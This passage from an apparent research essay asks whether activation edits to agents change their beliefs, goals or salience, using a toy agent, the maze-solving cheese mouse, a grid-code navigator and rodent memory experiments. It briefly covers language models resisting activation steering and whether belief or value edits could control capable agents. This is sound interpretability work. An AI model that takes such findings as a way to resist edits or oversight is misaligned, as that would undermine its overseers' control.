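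The stop action separates the replaced goal from the sustained belief edit only if the belief edit isn't too strong. An edit that set P(X) to 0.9999 would push the agent past its 99% threshold, and the agent would declare that it had found a ball it could not see. A researcher should therefore find out how sure the unedited agent has to be before it stops, and keep the edit below that level.

How often the unedited agent stops by mistake also matters. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) tests AI models that navigate buildings and search for objects, and it counts a run without a stop as a failure. A separate instance of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the tested models, checked the last few images the agents received before 953 of their stops. It classified the object as visible in 699 cases, not visible in 129, and uncertain in the rest. These agents were unedited, yet some apparently stopped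 when the object was not in view. Stopping where there is no target therefore suggests a new goal only if the edited agent does it more often than the unedited one.

### Stopping a sustained edit

The contradicted-target test still can't distinguish the sustained belief edit from the replaced goal. Ending the belief edit while the ball is in view separates them. The belief-edited agent starts again from P(X) = 0.95, but it can now keep what it learns, and it turns round after two more sightings. The agent with the replaced goal keeps walking, because Bayes' rule changes its probabilities but not v or w. In this agent, beliefs fade under contrary perception and goals persist, as Smith's criterion requires, because it was designed that way.

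Contrary evidence can also sometimes overcome a sustained edit, despite what the definition implies. In this example, the researcher resets the probabilities after each look. If the reset came before the look, every choice would take one fresh sighting into account. With P(X) set to 0.95, the agent would still go to X, because after the sighting X would have a probability of 0.64 and Y 0.33. With P(X) set to 0.90, a single sighting would put Y slightly ahead, and the agent would go to the ball even with the edit still running. The two locations would be equally likely with P(X) set to about 0.91. Something similar could happen in a neural network if information about the ball reached later layers without passing through the edit.

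Language models sometimes recover in this way. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their assigned task. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly interrupted itself and returned to the task 3.8% of the time, while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often.

Many real edits fall between one-time and fully sustained. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers edited the agent's activations to send it along the longer of two routes. At every step, they marked the squares of the short route as ones it would never enter. They also marked the direction that led onto the long route, but only until the agent had turned onto it. The agent took the long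 route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steers a language model with an edit that fades. Adding the same change at every step often made the model repeat single words, so Xie starts with a strong edit and weakens it until, after eight or nine steps, it has little influence on the output. In an experiment with contrary evidence, a fading edit would make the result depend on when the evidence arrived. The same sighting could fail to turn the agent at the third step but succeed at the tenth, even if the edit had installed the same kind of state in both cases. The researcher would need to record how strong the edit was when the evidence arrived.

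### What the tester can infer

So far the agent has always chosen the cell with the highest score. Real agents are less consistent, so a tester has to work with rates. In a common model, also used by Okcu and colleagues, the probability of choosing each option is proportional to exp(β × score), and a larger β means fewer lapses. Suppose β is 2.3 and the agent has seen the ball at Y twice. If it chooses only between X and Y, it turns to the ball in about 90% of trials after the one-time belief edit, about 10% under the sustained belief edit, and about 9% with the replaced goal, which we can also round to 10%.

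The tester runs ten trials, and the agent turns away from X in eight. Each turn is nine times as likely under a one-time belief edit as under a replaced goal, and each failure to turn is nine times as likely under the replaced goal. The evidence therefore favours the one-time belief edit by

9⁸ ÷ 9² = 9⁶ = 531,441 to 1

Even someone who initially thought it a thousand times more likely that the edit had replaced the agent's goal should now be fairly sure that it had not.

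The result is much weaker evidence against the added goal. With w at 0.6, that agent would turn to the ball in about 71% of trials, which fits eight out of ten slightly better than 90% does. The same is true of the salience edit. Turning to the ball in eight trials out of ten shows that the agent still cares about the ball and can respond to seeing it, but not that it ever had a false belief about where the ball was.

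The tester also has to settle what each explanation predicts before seeing the results. A tester who chooses w afterwards can make an added goal fit almost any rate of turning. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability reproduces any pattern of behaviour perfectly. Since some goal will always fit the results, finding one that fits is not evidence that the agent has it.

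If the agent turned away in only two trials out of ten, the same odds, 531,441 to 1, would favour the replaced goal instead. That figure depends heavily on assuming that mistaken agents turn away 90% of the time. If they did so only half the time, two turns out of ten would favour the replaced goal by just 4.4 to 1. Real agents can be slow to update, a problem that *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) calls "belief inertia", so the tester has to measure this rate in the unedited agent. The ten trials also have to be independent. An agent with no randomness will do the same thing every time in the same maze, so repeating a trial ten times provides no more evidence than running it once.

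Measuring beliefs and preferences directly might help identify a salience edit. Okcu and colleagues define the belief–action gap as the value an agent loses, by its own estimate, when it doesn't take the best action given its beliefs. The gap is large if an agent knows the ball is at Y and values only the ball, but a strong pull draws it past, whereas the gap is zero if the agent goes past because it has an added goal worth more than the ball.

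The gap is hard to measure accurately. Okcu and colleagues estimated it in an unedited language model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. The average gap was 0.47 before the model reasoned about its move and 0.27 afterwards. But the model had four moves to choose from, and their estimate of its preferences predicted at most 45% of its moves in situations held back for testing. A gap in an edited agent could come from the edit, from the agent's ordinary lapses or from errors in the estimate.

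None of these calculations can distinguish a sustained belief edit from a replaced goal when the ball is in view. Both predict that the agent will turn away in 10% of trials, so every result is equally likely under either, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many trials are run. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) includes a proof that an observer can work out most of an agent's rewards from its choices, but only if the observer already knows several other things, including the agent's initial belief. An edit of unknown effect leaves that belief uncertain. The odds can shift only in trials where the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as those in which the edit stops.

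## The maze-solving mouse that walks past visible cheese

The experiments with the cheese-seeking mouse came close to a contradicted-target test, although nobody designed them as one. Mini and colleagues changed a single activation in the network that guides the mouse, and in several mazes the mouse walked to a spot they had chosen while the cheese was visible elsewhere. They described this as steering the network's goals. A reader of their online post asked why they did not describe it as changing where the network believes the cheese is.

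### A mouse that already ignores cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network on a maze game. At every step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and returns probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for doing nothing. It has 3.5 million weights and no memory, so its choice depends only on the current picture. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the episode (a single run through a maze).

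When Mini and colleagues put the cheese away from the top-right corner of the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. They examined 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", a junction where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The unedited mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest it left visible cheese behind without any steering, so a steered mouse that walks past cheese may be doing what it would have done anyway.

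Mini and colleagues could predict 82.4% of the unedited mouse's choices from three distances: the cheese's distance from the top-right corner, its walking distance from the junction, and its straight-line distance from the junction. The straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent that only wants to reach the cheese in few steps. It contributes little to the prediction, and the researchers are less sure of its role than of the walking distance's, but it suggests that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is nearby in the picture.

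Distance from the corner has a stronger effect. In one maze the mouse detours four squares to fetch cheese towards the top right, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese near the bottom left. An agent with a settled desire for cheese would be unlikely to behave like this. The cheese's pull seems to depend on its location, which resembles salience more than desire.

### Changing one activation out of 32,768

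About halfway through the network, one layer produces 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The layer has 32,768 activations in all. The researchers moved the cheese and found eleven channels whose high values moved with it. In channel 55, the one they used most, the value is normally about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere.

To test what information these channels carry, they used a method they call resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, recorded the eleven channels' activations, and wrote those values over the same channels while the network processed the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should redirect the mouse when the second maze has its cheese in a different place and change nothing when the cheese is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in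 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% shows that the channels carry some information besides the position of the cheese. The 40% would fall short of 100% even if the channels carried that position perfectly, because the new location may lie along the branch the mouse was already taking, and a mouse heading for the corner may not respond to the cheese at all. The result was weaker on a finer measure, the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Resampling shifted the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other random channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues had expected a wider gap, though an average over so many squares could hide large changes at a few junctions.

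To steer the mouse, the researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the value that real cheese produces. The mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the place in the maze that corresponds to the edited activation. It did so less reliably when that place was far from the route to the top-right corner, and in some mazes the edit didn't change the mouse's most likely path. One of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes, with the cheese left in place, editing about eleven activations would get the mouse to the top left half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

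For a systematic measurement, the researchers took the cheese out of the maze and calculated a score for each possible target square:

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target, p₁ is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at the start of that path, p₂ is the same probability at the next square, and so on. The root turns the product into a kind of average per step, so long and short paths can be compared. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square gave higher scores than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

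On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse has a 1.3% chance of making all ten moves without a pause or a wrong turn (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). It should reach the target more often than that, because it can hesitate or turn back and still get there, but the score does not measure how often it arrives.

### Hiding the cheese from the mouse

Before the researchers found channel 55, they tried a cruder edit. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, keeping the mouse at its starting square, and took the difference between the two sets of 32,768 activations to get a "cheese vector". They subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

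The researchers first thought the vector might measure a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding it should then have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it had very little effect. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, then suggested that the vector affected whether the network could detect cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would only strengthen the signal of cheese that the network had already detected.

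Grietzer's hypothesis implies that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The researchers found that it worked when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, even though the walls were different. The hypothesis also implies that subtracting the vector should have the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. This prediction could have failed, because the researchers computed the vector with the mouse at its starting square but applied it everywhere else too. In two of the mazes they show, the mouse behaved almost identically in both conditions, but in a third it did not. They concluded that hiding the cheese is a good approximation of what the vector does but doesn't fully explain it. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's movements incoherent.

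In a follow-up post, Turner, who supervised the project, tried the cheese vector on sibling networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in larger or smaller regions. It worked about the same way in every network that ever took a detour to reach cheese. Turner also made a vector for the top-right corner by taking the difference between a maze with an open corridor to the extreme top right and the same maze without the corridor. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner. Subtracting it did not keep the mouse away, and Turner could not explain why.

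Turner presented both vectors as motivational, but they may instead change what the mouse perceives. That would explain why adding the cheese vector does little, since the cheese is already in the picture, and why subtracting the top-right vector does little, since the picture contains no corridor to hide. If this is right, a mouse with the top-right vector added moves as though a corridor were open.

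One of Turner's other results fits this explanation. A top-right vector from a three-by-three maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. The game places small mazes in the centre of a fixed frame and fills the rest with walls, so the top right of a three-by-three maze is near the middle of a large one. A signal tied to a position in the picture would send the mouse there, whereas a desire for the corner should have sent it to the larger maze's top-right corner. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because in another maze the vector seemed to produce a general tendency to go up and then right.

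### The argument over channel 55

A reader commenting on the online post by Mini and colleagues asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reader thought the belief was at least as likely, since moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's model of where the cheese is.

The cheese-vector results and a detail of the resampling experiment both support the reader's interpretation. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze whose cheese was far from the top-right corner, the mouse ignored the new location and went to the corner, as it often does when real cheese is in such places. The edited location therefore seems to affect the mouse as seeing cheese there would.

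The edited layer is also only halfway through the network, where information from one part of the picture has not yet spread to all the rest. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only 100 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in a corner only 25. The layer can register cheese at a particular place, but only later layers can compare distant cheese and the corner as destinations. An edit at this depth is therefore more likely to change the network's representation of what is in the maze than its choice of destination.

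Turner replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as part of retargeting its motivation. A motivation in a network must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations. Turner used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to some region of the maze. That region follows the cheese when there is any. On this definition, changing the input that selects the region changes the motivation.

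Grietzer's reason was instead that the several channels that track the cheese seem to start separate computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. We would expect copies of a single belief to be interchangeable, so this difference suggests that each channel is already tied to a particular way of pursuing the cheese.

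Turner's side could add that, in this network, a belief about where the cheese is would be hard to distinguish from an attraction to it, because the network can use the cheese's position only to move toward it or ignore it. The network cannot report the position or remember it for later, and it never has to avoid the cheese.

A commenter called CatGoddess accepted that motivation must reduce to simple operations and that changing the agent's belief about the cheese can redirect it. But CatGoddess doubted that belief edits would give anyone control over a more capable agent, because if an agent makes complicated plans, knowing what it believes does not tell us what kind of thing it will do. Suppose an agent's job was to keep cheese away from mice. If an edit made it believe there was cheese at X, it might go to X to remove the cheese, or it might block the corridor and never go near X. CatGoddess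 thought changing the agent's values would be more dependable. Turner agreed that belief edits would not give this kind of control, but was more interested in how training produces motivations.

By this point the two sides disagreed more about the word "motivation" than about the network. A goal edit here would mean that the steered mouse knows where the cheese is but would rather be at the dot, and neither side claimed that. But Mini and colleagues wrote in the paper that they had steered "which goals the policy pursued", which readers could easily take to mean a goal edit.

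Besides choosing moves, the network estimates how much reward is still to come, which its training method relies on. This estimate might help to settle the matter. If the network represents the cheese as being at the dot, the estimate should rise as the mouse approaches the dot, as it presumably does with real cheese. If the mouse is only drawn to the dot, the estimate could stay flat, or fall as the real cheese gets farther away. A rise would not be conclusive, because the estimate and the choice of moves draw on the same late layer, but it would show that the edit affects more than the mouse's movements. The researchers measured only the effect on movements.

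### The cheese as contrary evidence

In the successful demonstrations with channel 55, the mouse went to the dot while the real cheese stayed in the picture. A belief edit would have led to the same behaviour as a goal edit, because the edit was sustained and the network had no memory. The result therefore doesn't show that the edit changed a goal, even though the simple predictions for a contradicted target would imply that it did.

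The cheese and the edit are also both present from the first step, so an observer cannot compare the mouse's path before and after the evidence arrives. The demonstrations can only show which of two signals has more influence when both are present.

Even that comparison depends on how much of the real signal the edit leaves in place. When the researchers set one activation to +5.5, they left the 0.6 at the real cheese unchanged. The later layers then received something like a maze with two pieces of cheese, one much more conspicuous. The game has only one piece of cheese per maze, so the network had no reason to learn how to handle two, or that one of them must be a mistake. A mouse that treated both signals as real cheese could choose the piece at the dot without disregarding the cheese it saw.

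In another version, the researchers replaced all of channel 55's values with −0.2, except for +5.6 at the target. This erased the channel's record of the real cheese. The mouse went to the target about as readily as before, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less. A mouse that walks past the cheese after this edit is not overriding contrary evidence in channel 55, because the channel no longer contains any. The other ten channels still carry evidence of the real cheese, as do the parts of the network that the researchers did not identify.

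| Edit | What happens to the real cheese signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One activation in channel 55 set to +5.5 | Remains, and competes with the edit | Mouse often goes to the dot; path score 0.647 with no cheese in the maze |
| One activation in each of the eleven channels set to +1.0 | Remains, and competes with the edit | Path score 0.695 with no cheese in the maze |
| All of channel 55 replaced | Erased from channel 55 only | Similar steering; slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese |
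| All eleven channels resampled from a maze with cheese elsewhere | Erased from all eleven; remains in other parts of the network | Likeliest action changes in 40% of mazes |
| Cheese vector subtracted | Mostly cancelled across the layer | Median probability of choosing the cheese falls from 0.81 to 0.03 |

The single-activation edit is the best candidate here for a contradicted-target test because it leaves the contrary evidence intact. Its results depend heavily on its strength. The researchers tried a range of values on one maze and chose +5.5 because it steered well, but an edit that strong may simply outweigh the cheese. The demonstrations do not show how the mouse would choose between real cheese and a dot with the same value of 0.6.

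One hypothesis about this network is that each component pushes toward a particular move and the last layers add up the pushes. If so, the mouse should shift gradually from the cheese to the dot as the value rises. We would expect a gradual shift from a salience edit, but it would also happen if the activation represented the network's confidence that there is cheese at the dot, so it would not rule out a belief edit.

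### What happens at the red dot

Mini and colleagues do not report, in either the paper or the online post, what the mouse does once it reaches the dot. The path score doesn't measure this because the calculation ends with the move onto the target square. The one exception is when the target is the square where the mouse starts. The score is then the probability that the mouse does nothing there, which is close to what a phantom-target test would measure, but the published averages combine it with the scores for every other square.

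The researchers also published diagrams with an arrow at each square showing which way the mouse tends to move. Each arrow's horizontal component is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and its vertical component is the probability of going up minus that of going down. A missing arrow at the dot could mean that the mouse stays there or that it is equally likely to leave in opposite directions. The dot's location is also approximate, since each activation in the 16-by-16 grid covers about one and a half squares of the 25-by-25 maze in each direction.

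If the mouse did stand still at the dot, this would be weak evidence that it was satisfied. It has no action for signalling that it has found the cheese. Langosco and colleagues used the same network design for several games, so the network has fifteen outputs, and seven of them mean "do nothing" in the maze. A network with no preference among its outputs would therefore do nothing 47% of the time. The unedited mouse also comes to rest in places without cheese, such as a dead end well below the top-right corner in one maze.

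The mouse's behavior at the dot is hard to predict from its training, because training episodes ended whenever it reached the cheese. It had crossed many empty squares, but it had never had to move on from the place where its cheese-tracking channels were most active, so its behavior there is a side effect of what it learned in other situations.

Even a complete recording would probably not distinguish the explanations. While the edit lasts, a mouse at the dot receives the same picture and the same edited activation at every step, so its action probabilities stay the same. If it steps away, the edit is likely to draw it back, so it would hover around the dot whether it believed the cheese was there, wanted to be there or was only attracted to the spot. Removing the edit when the mouse arrives would not help, because a network without memory would keep no trace of the edit.

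Both tests therefore need an agent with memory. The Sokoban-playing agent mentioned earlier carries activations from one step to the next, but the researchers reapplied part of their edit at every step, so the agent had little chance to correct it.

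## A simulated navigator, rats and mice at a goal that is not there

A phantom-target test needs an agent with a memory and a record of what it does on arrival, and the maze mouse provided neither. An older experiment comes closer. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) sent a simulated agent to a place where there was no goal. The agent went straight there and circled. The researchers likened this to how rats behave in a pool after an experimenter removes their escape platform.

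### An agent sent to an empty spot

The agent searched a square arena, 2.5 metres on each side, for a goal it could not see. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and the program moved the agent to a random place, from which it had to return to the same goal. An episode lasted 5,400 steps, or about 90 seconds, and the goal then moved somewhere new.

One network tracked the agent's position from its movements and occasional visual information, and represented the position as a pattern of 256 activations. A second network chose the moves. At every step, it received the pattern for the agent's current position and a stored copy of the pattern from the last time the agent reached the goal. Banino and colleagues call the stored copy the "goal grid code". It was all zeros until the agent first found the goal in an episode, and each later arrival replaced it with a new one.

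The agent explored until it first found the goal, and then usually returned to it directly. It averaged 289 points per episode, so it reached the goal about 29 times, or roughly once every three seconds. Banino and colleagues also trained a version without the goal code, which scored only 123. The second network has its own memory, but this was evidently a poor substitute for the code.

To test whether the code alone could direct the agent, the researchers froze a trained agent's weights and let it reach the goal six times. They then replaced the goal code with the pattern from a random point the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that point and circled it. This looks like a sustained edit, because the second network receives the code at every step and the code is normally renewed only when the agent reaches a goal. The researchers do not say what would have happened to the fake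 code if the agent had run into the real goal.

The published evidence for the circling is a diagram that appears to show a single path to the fake goal. The methods describe one agent and one run, and the researchers don't report how wide the circles were, how long they lasted or what the agent did next. They averaged the agent's ordinary performance over 100 episodes, so they could have run a fuller test. But they only wanted to show that the code could direct the agent to an arbitrary place, and one run is enough to show that.

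Their descriptions don't settle whether they edited the agent's goal or its beliefs. The name "goal grid code" suggests a goal edit. But in *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, a summary for general readers, Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) write that an agent that has reached the goal and stored the code "now knows the location of the goal". If storing the code amounts to knowing the location, the fake code gave the agent a false belief about where the goal was.

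### Why the agent might circle

The agent may have been searching. Its estimate of its own position was off by 12 cm on average after 15 seconds of movement, so even with a correct code it would sometimes arrive slightly to one side of the goal. Because it could not see the goal, it would then have to move around until it reached the right spot, and training would have rewarded this search. If so, the agent falsely believed that the goal was nearby, and the circling was the last stage of an ordinary approach that never succeeded.

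It may instead have reached the place it was trying to reach and had no way to stop. All six of its actions were movements, so it could not declare the search finished. It could have stayed closer to the spot by turning in place, but it had never needed to learn that because the program had always moved it away as soon as it reached a goal.

A simpler explanation is that the second network may have learned to move in whatever direction makes the current pattern more like the goal code. This requires neither a belief about the goal nor a wish to be at the spot. An agent following that rule could overshoot the spot, turn back and overshoot again for as long as the code stayed the same. Under this explanation, the intervention is closest to a salience edit.

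A longer recording, with a few more measurements, could help to separate these explanations:

| Measurement | Searching for the goal | Staying where it wants to be | Following the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the spot over time | Grows as the agent covers new ground | Stays as small as its movements allow | Settles at a value set by its speed and turning |
| Estimate of future reward | High on arrival, then falls with each empty pass | Stays steady | Stays steady |
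| Exploration after the researcher resets the code to zeros | Avoids the area it has already searched | Treats the area like any other | Treats the area like any other |

The second network produces an estimate of future reward along with its moves. Banino and colleagues mapped this estimate in a maze with several rooms and found that it roughly followed the straight-line distance to the goal. The weights were frozen at the fake goal, so a drop in the estimate from one pass to the next would probably come from the network's memory of the previous passes. Such a drop would be good evidence that the agent had expected to find something.

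Even if the circles never widened, the agent could have had a false belief. The goal never moved within an episode, so the goal code was never out of date in training, and the agent had no reason to learn to doubt it. The code was also all zeros until the agent found the goal. If the network had learned to explore only when the code was all zeros, the fake code would have prevented exploration whatever the agent found at the spot.

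It would help to have an unedited baseline, in which the researchers leave the true goal code in place, remove the real goal, and watch the agent return to where the goal used to be. If it circled there in the same way and for as long as it did with the fake code, the fake code would be working like the agent's own memory of the goal. Experimenters have long tested rats by removing a goal in this way.

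### The water maze with its platform removed

*Morris water maze* (Morris, 2008) describes a task in which a rat or mouse swims in a large circular pool until it finds a platform hidden under the water. Nothing near the platform marks its position, so the animal normally has to remember where the platform is. In a probe trial after training, the experimenter removes the platform and lets the animal swim for a fixed time, often 60 seconds.

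*Deletion of RAGE Causes Hyperactivity and Increased Sensitivity to Auditory Stimuli*, a study of mice lacking the RAGE gene, gives a typical procedure. After four days of training, each mouse started from the side of the pool opposite the platform's old position. The researchers counted how often it crossed that position and the equivalent positions in the other three quarters of the pool, and timed how long it spent in each quarter. A mouse that remembers nothing should spend about 25% of its time in each. The other three positions serve as controls, because a mouse that swims laps at the right distance from the wall will often cross the platform's old position, but will cross the others just as often.

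Neuroscientists usually take a preference for the platform's old position as a sign that the animal expects the platform to be there. The position has no other obvious appeal, since the animal is trying to get out of the water and there is only water there. The experimenter also knows how the mistake arose. Removing the platform made the animal's accurate memory wrong, with no need to edit its brain.

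An animal that is mistaken about where the goal is should eventually look elsewhere, and mice do. In the Barnes maze, a dry alternative to the water maze, the animal escapes through a hole into a box, and on probe trials the experimenter closes the hole. *Assessment of spatial learning and memory in the Barnes maze task*, a review of the method, cites a warning by O'Leary and Brown against probe trials longer than three and a half minutes. By then the mice know that the escape box is gone and have started exploring other parts of the maze, so the time they spend near the old hole underestimates what they remember. The ten-cell agent also paused and then searched, leaving X after three empty looks.

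Experimenters also repeat the probe trial to test for extinction, the weakening of the animal's preference. *Cytoplasmic FUS triggers early behavioral alterations linked to cortical neuronal hyperactivity* describes a probe trial 18 days after training and two extinction tests at two-hour intervals. A probe trial can therefore change the expectation it measures. The mice in *The Kinase Function of MSK1 Regulates BDNF Signaling to CREB* had three probe trials over a week, with a platform that rose into place after the first 60 seconds. Mice that kept searching could still find the platform, which presumably kept the earlier trials from weakening the expectation measured in the later ones.

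If a preference fades, that alone is weak evidence that it came from a false belief. A place where an animal has often escaped may become attractive in itself, and that attraction would also weaken once escape was no longer possible there. Habits can fade too. *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition*, a study of extinction in food mazes, concludes that how well different extinction procedures work depends on which memory system the animal used to learn the task. How fast a preference fades may therefore depend more on how the animal learned it than on whether it comes from a belief or a desire.

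Showing the animal a platform somewhere else would be a sharper test. In *A novel, rapidly acquired and persistent spatial memory task*, rats had 12 training trials with a flag marking the platform and three without it, so they could learn what a marked platform looks like. If an experimenter then put a flagged platform on the far side of the pool, a rat that searched the old position only because it expected to escape there should swim to the flag. A rat that went to the old position first would probably be following a habit or an attraction to that place, unless it had failed to notice the flag.

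Unlike most of these animals, the simulated agent had to learn a new location in every episode. A closer comparison is a version of the water maze in which the platform moves each day. *Spatial memory* compares rats in this task to a commuter who has to find a free space in the station car park every morning and remember it until the evening. These rats have reason to learn that yesterday's location is out of date, but they have little reason to expect the location to change during the day, just as the agent had little reason to expect it to change during an episode.

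### Mice licking in the wrong part of a corridor

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, that are active mainly when an animal is in a particular place. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) activated these cells while mice were somewhere else.

Each mouse ran on a wheel with its head held still and moved through a projected corridor two metres long. To earn sugar water, it had to reach a reward zone between 160 and 179 cm from the start, stay there for three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times outside the zone, the trial ended. The mice succeeded in 61% of trials before the stimulation.

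The researchers recorded about 600 neurons per session and picked out the place cells that were normally active in the reward zone. Whenever the mouse reached 105 cm, well short of the zone, a laser stimulated these cells for one second. About 15 of them responded in an average session. Over 12 sessions, the eight mice licked more at 105 cm than before, and the increase tended to be larger when more cells responded. The mice did not lick more when the researchers instead stimulated place cells for the start of the corridor, or a larger number of neurons that were not place cells.

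This suggests a belief edit, though the false belief would be about the mouse's own location, namely that it was in the reward zone. The experiment was also close to a contradicted-target test, because the mouse could see from landmarks in the corridor where it really was, and it licked anyway.

Training might also have linked the reward-zone cells directly to licking, so that stimulating them could trigger licks without any belief. The results from stimulating the start-zone cells are evidence against this as a full explanation. When the researchers stimulated those cells halfway along the corridor, the mice spent more time beyond the reward zone than before. In sessions where they overshot more often, they also licked less in the zone on the trials when they ran past it. A mouse that thinks it is still near the start should run too far and lick less in the zone, whereas an attraction to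 the start would give it no reason to overshoot. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the stimulation set back the mouse's internal record of how far it had run, and that the landmarks did not fully correct it.

The belief edit was at best partial. A mouse that was sure it had reached the reward zone should have stopped and waited for three seconds, but average running speed around 105 cm did not change significantly. The stimulation may have ended too soon, or the landmarks may have outweighed it. Robinson and colleagues estimate that one or two of the stimulated cells may have represented the reward rather than its location, so the edit could have included a direct signal that a reward was present.

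The extra licking disappeared in the five minutes after the stimulation ended, so the mice had not acquired a lasting desire to lick at 105 cm. They still licked less than before in the real reward zone, and many place cells had shifted their activity towards the middle of the corridor. The stimulation therefore disturbed the mice's record of the corridor for longer than it changed their behaviour at 105 cm.

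Over the trials with stimulation, the mice began to slow down more often around 105 cm, at first during the stimulation and in later trials before it started. They had apparently learned to anticipate something at 105 cm, even though they had never received sugar water there. If they had only been correcting a false belief, they should have slowed down less as the empty trials accumulated. The repeated stimulation may have taught them to expect a reward at 105 cm or made the place itself more attractive, but the slowing also disappeared once these trials ended.

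### Rewarding a place cell during sleep

De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation*, gave mice a preference for a place where they had never received a reward. Place cells also fire during sleep, when the mouse is elsewhere. In each of five mice, the researchers chose one place cell and noted where in an arena it was active. They then let the mouse sleep for an hour. Whenever they detected the cell firing, they used an electrode to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a bundle of nerve fibres. Mice find this stimulation so rewarding that they will work for it. Each mouse received nearly 600 stimulations on average.

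After waking, the mice explored the arena in one-minute trials, starting the first trial on the side opposite the cell's place. They reached the place sooner than they had before the pairing and spent four to five times as long there. Two other mice, for which the stimulation was not rewarding, showed no such preference.

The stimulation had stopped, so this was a one-time edit, and the mice could revise whatever it had left behind. It is unclear what the edit changed. Karim Benchenane, who led the research, described a mouse going straight to the place "as though it was waiting for a reward", according to IBTimes UK's *False memories implanted into sleeping mice to create happy place*. If the mouse expected a reward there, this was a belief edit. György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said in The Scientist's *Modifying Memories During Sleep* that the study had changed the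 "emotional value" of a location, which sounds more like a goal edit or a salience edit.

The behaviour at the empty place fits either description. The researchers measured how long the mice stayed, but a mouse could stay because it was looking for a reward or because it liked being there. Using brain stimulation as the reward made these harder to tell apart, because a mouse does not have to lick, eat or climb onto anything to receive it, so no action would show that the mouse was trying to collect a reward.

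Whether the preference faded is also uncertain. On three measures, the mice's behaviour differed significantly from their behaviour before the pairing in the first two trials, but not in the third and fourth. De Lavilléon and colleagues say this is consistent with extinction but is not statistical proof of it. With only five mice, a single animal can determine whether a result is significant. Their test gives p = 0.043, the figure they report, when all five mice change in the same direction. For time spent in the place, the last two trials gave p = 0.07, which corresponds to four mice still spending more time there than before the pairing and one, with the smallest change, spending less.

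Robinson and colleagues raise a different objection, that the rewarding stimulation probably reinforced the chosen cell and many other neurons active at the same time, so the experiment may have changed more than the mouse's memory of one place.

The study also included a group close to an unedited baseline. Seven mice received rewarding stimulation while awake whenever they entered a chosen area, and they too came to prefer it. They had good reason to expect a reward there until the researchers switched off the stimulation. If the preference created during sleep faded as fast as theirs, it would be behaving like an ordinary memory of reward. But with groups this small, only a large difference in the rates would be visible.

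### Consuming, searching and giving up

A tester can separately count the different things an animal does at an empty place. A rat can swim back and forth across the platform's old position, but it can climb out only if the platform is there. A mouse in the Barnes maze can linger at the closed hole but cannot escape through it. An animal that tries to consume something at the empty place is acting as if the target were there. If it inspects the place and moves on to others, it probably expected to find the target. Lingering without doing either suggests attraction or satisfaction.

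The simulated agent collected the reward automatically when it reached the goal, so its circling couldn't show whether it was trying to collect anything. Researchers could make collecting the reward a separate action, with a small penalty for using it in the wrong place. An agent that believed the goal was at the fake location should then keep trying to collect the reward there, at least at first, while one that was merely following the code might circle without trying.

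The corridor task already works much like this, because mice that lick too often outside the reward zone lose the trial. But a mouse in this task has to lick first to release the sugar water and then to drink it. No sugar water ever came at 105 cm, so the extra licks there must have been either attempts to get it or movements that the stimulation triggered directly.

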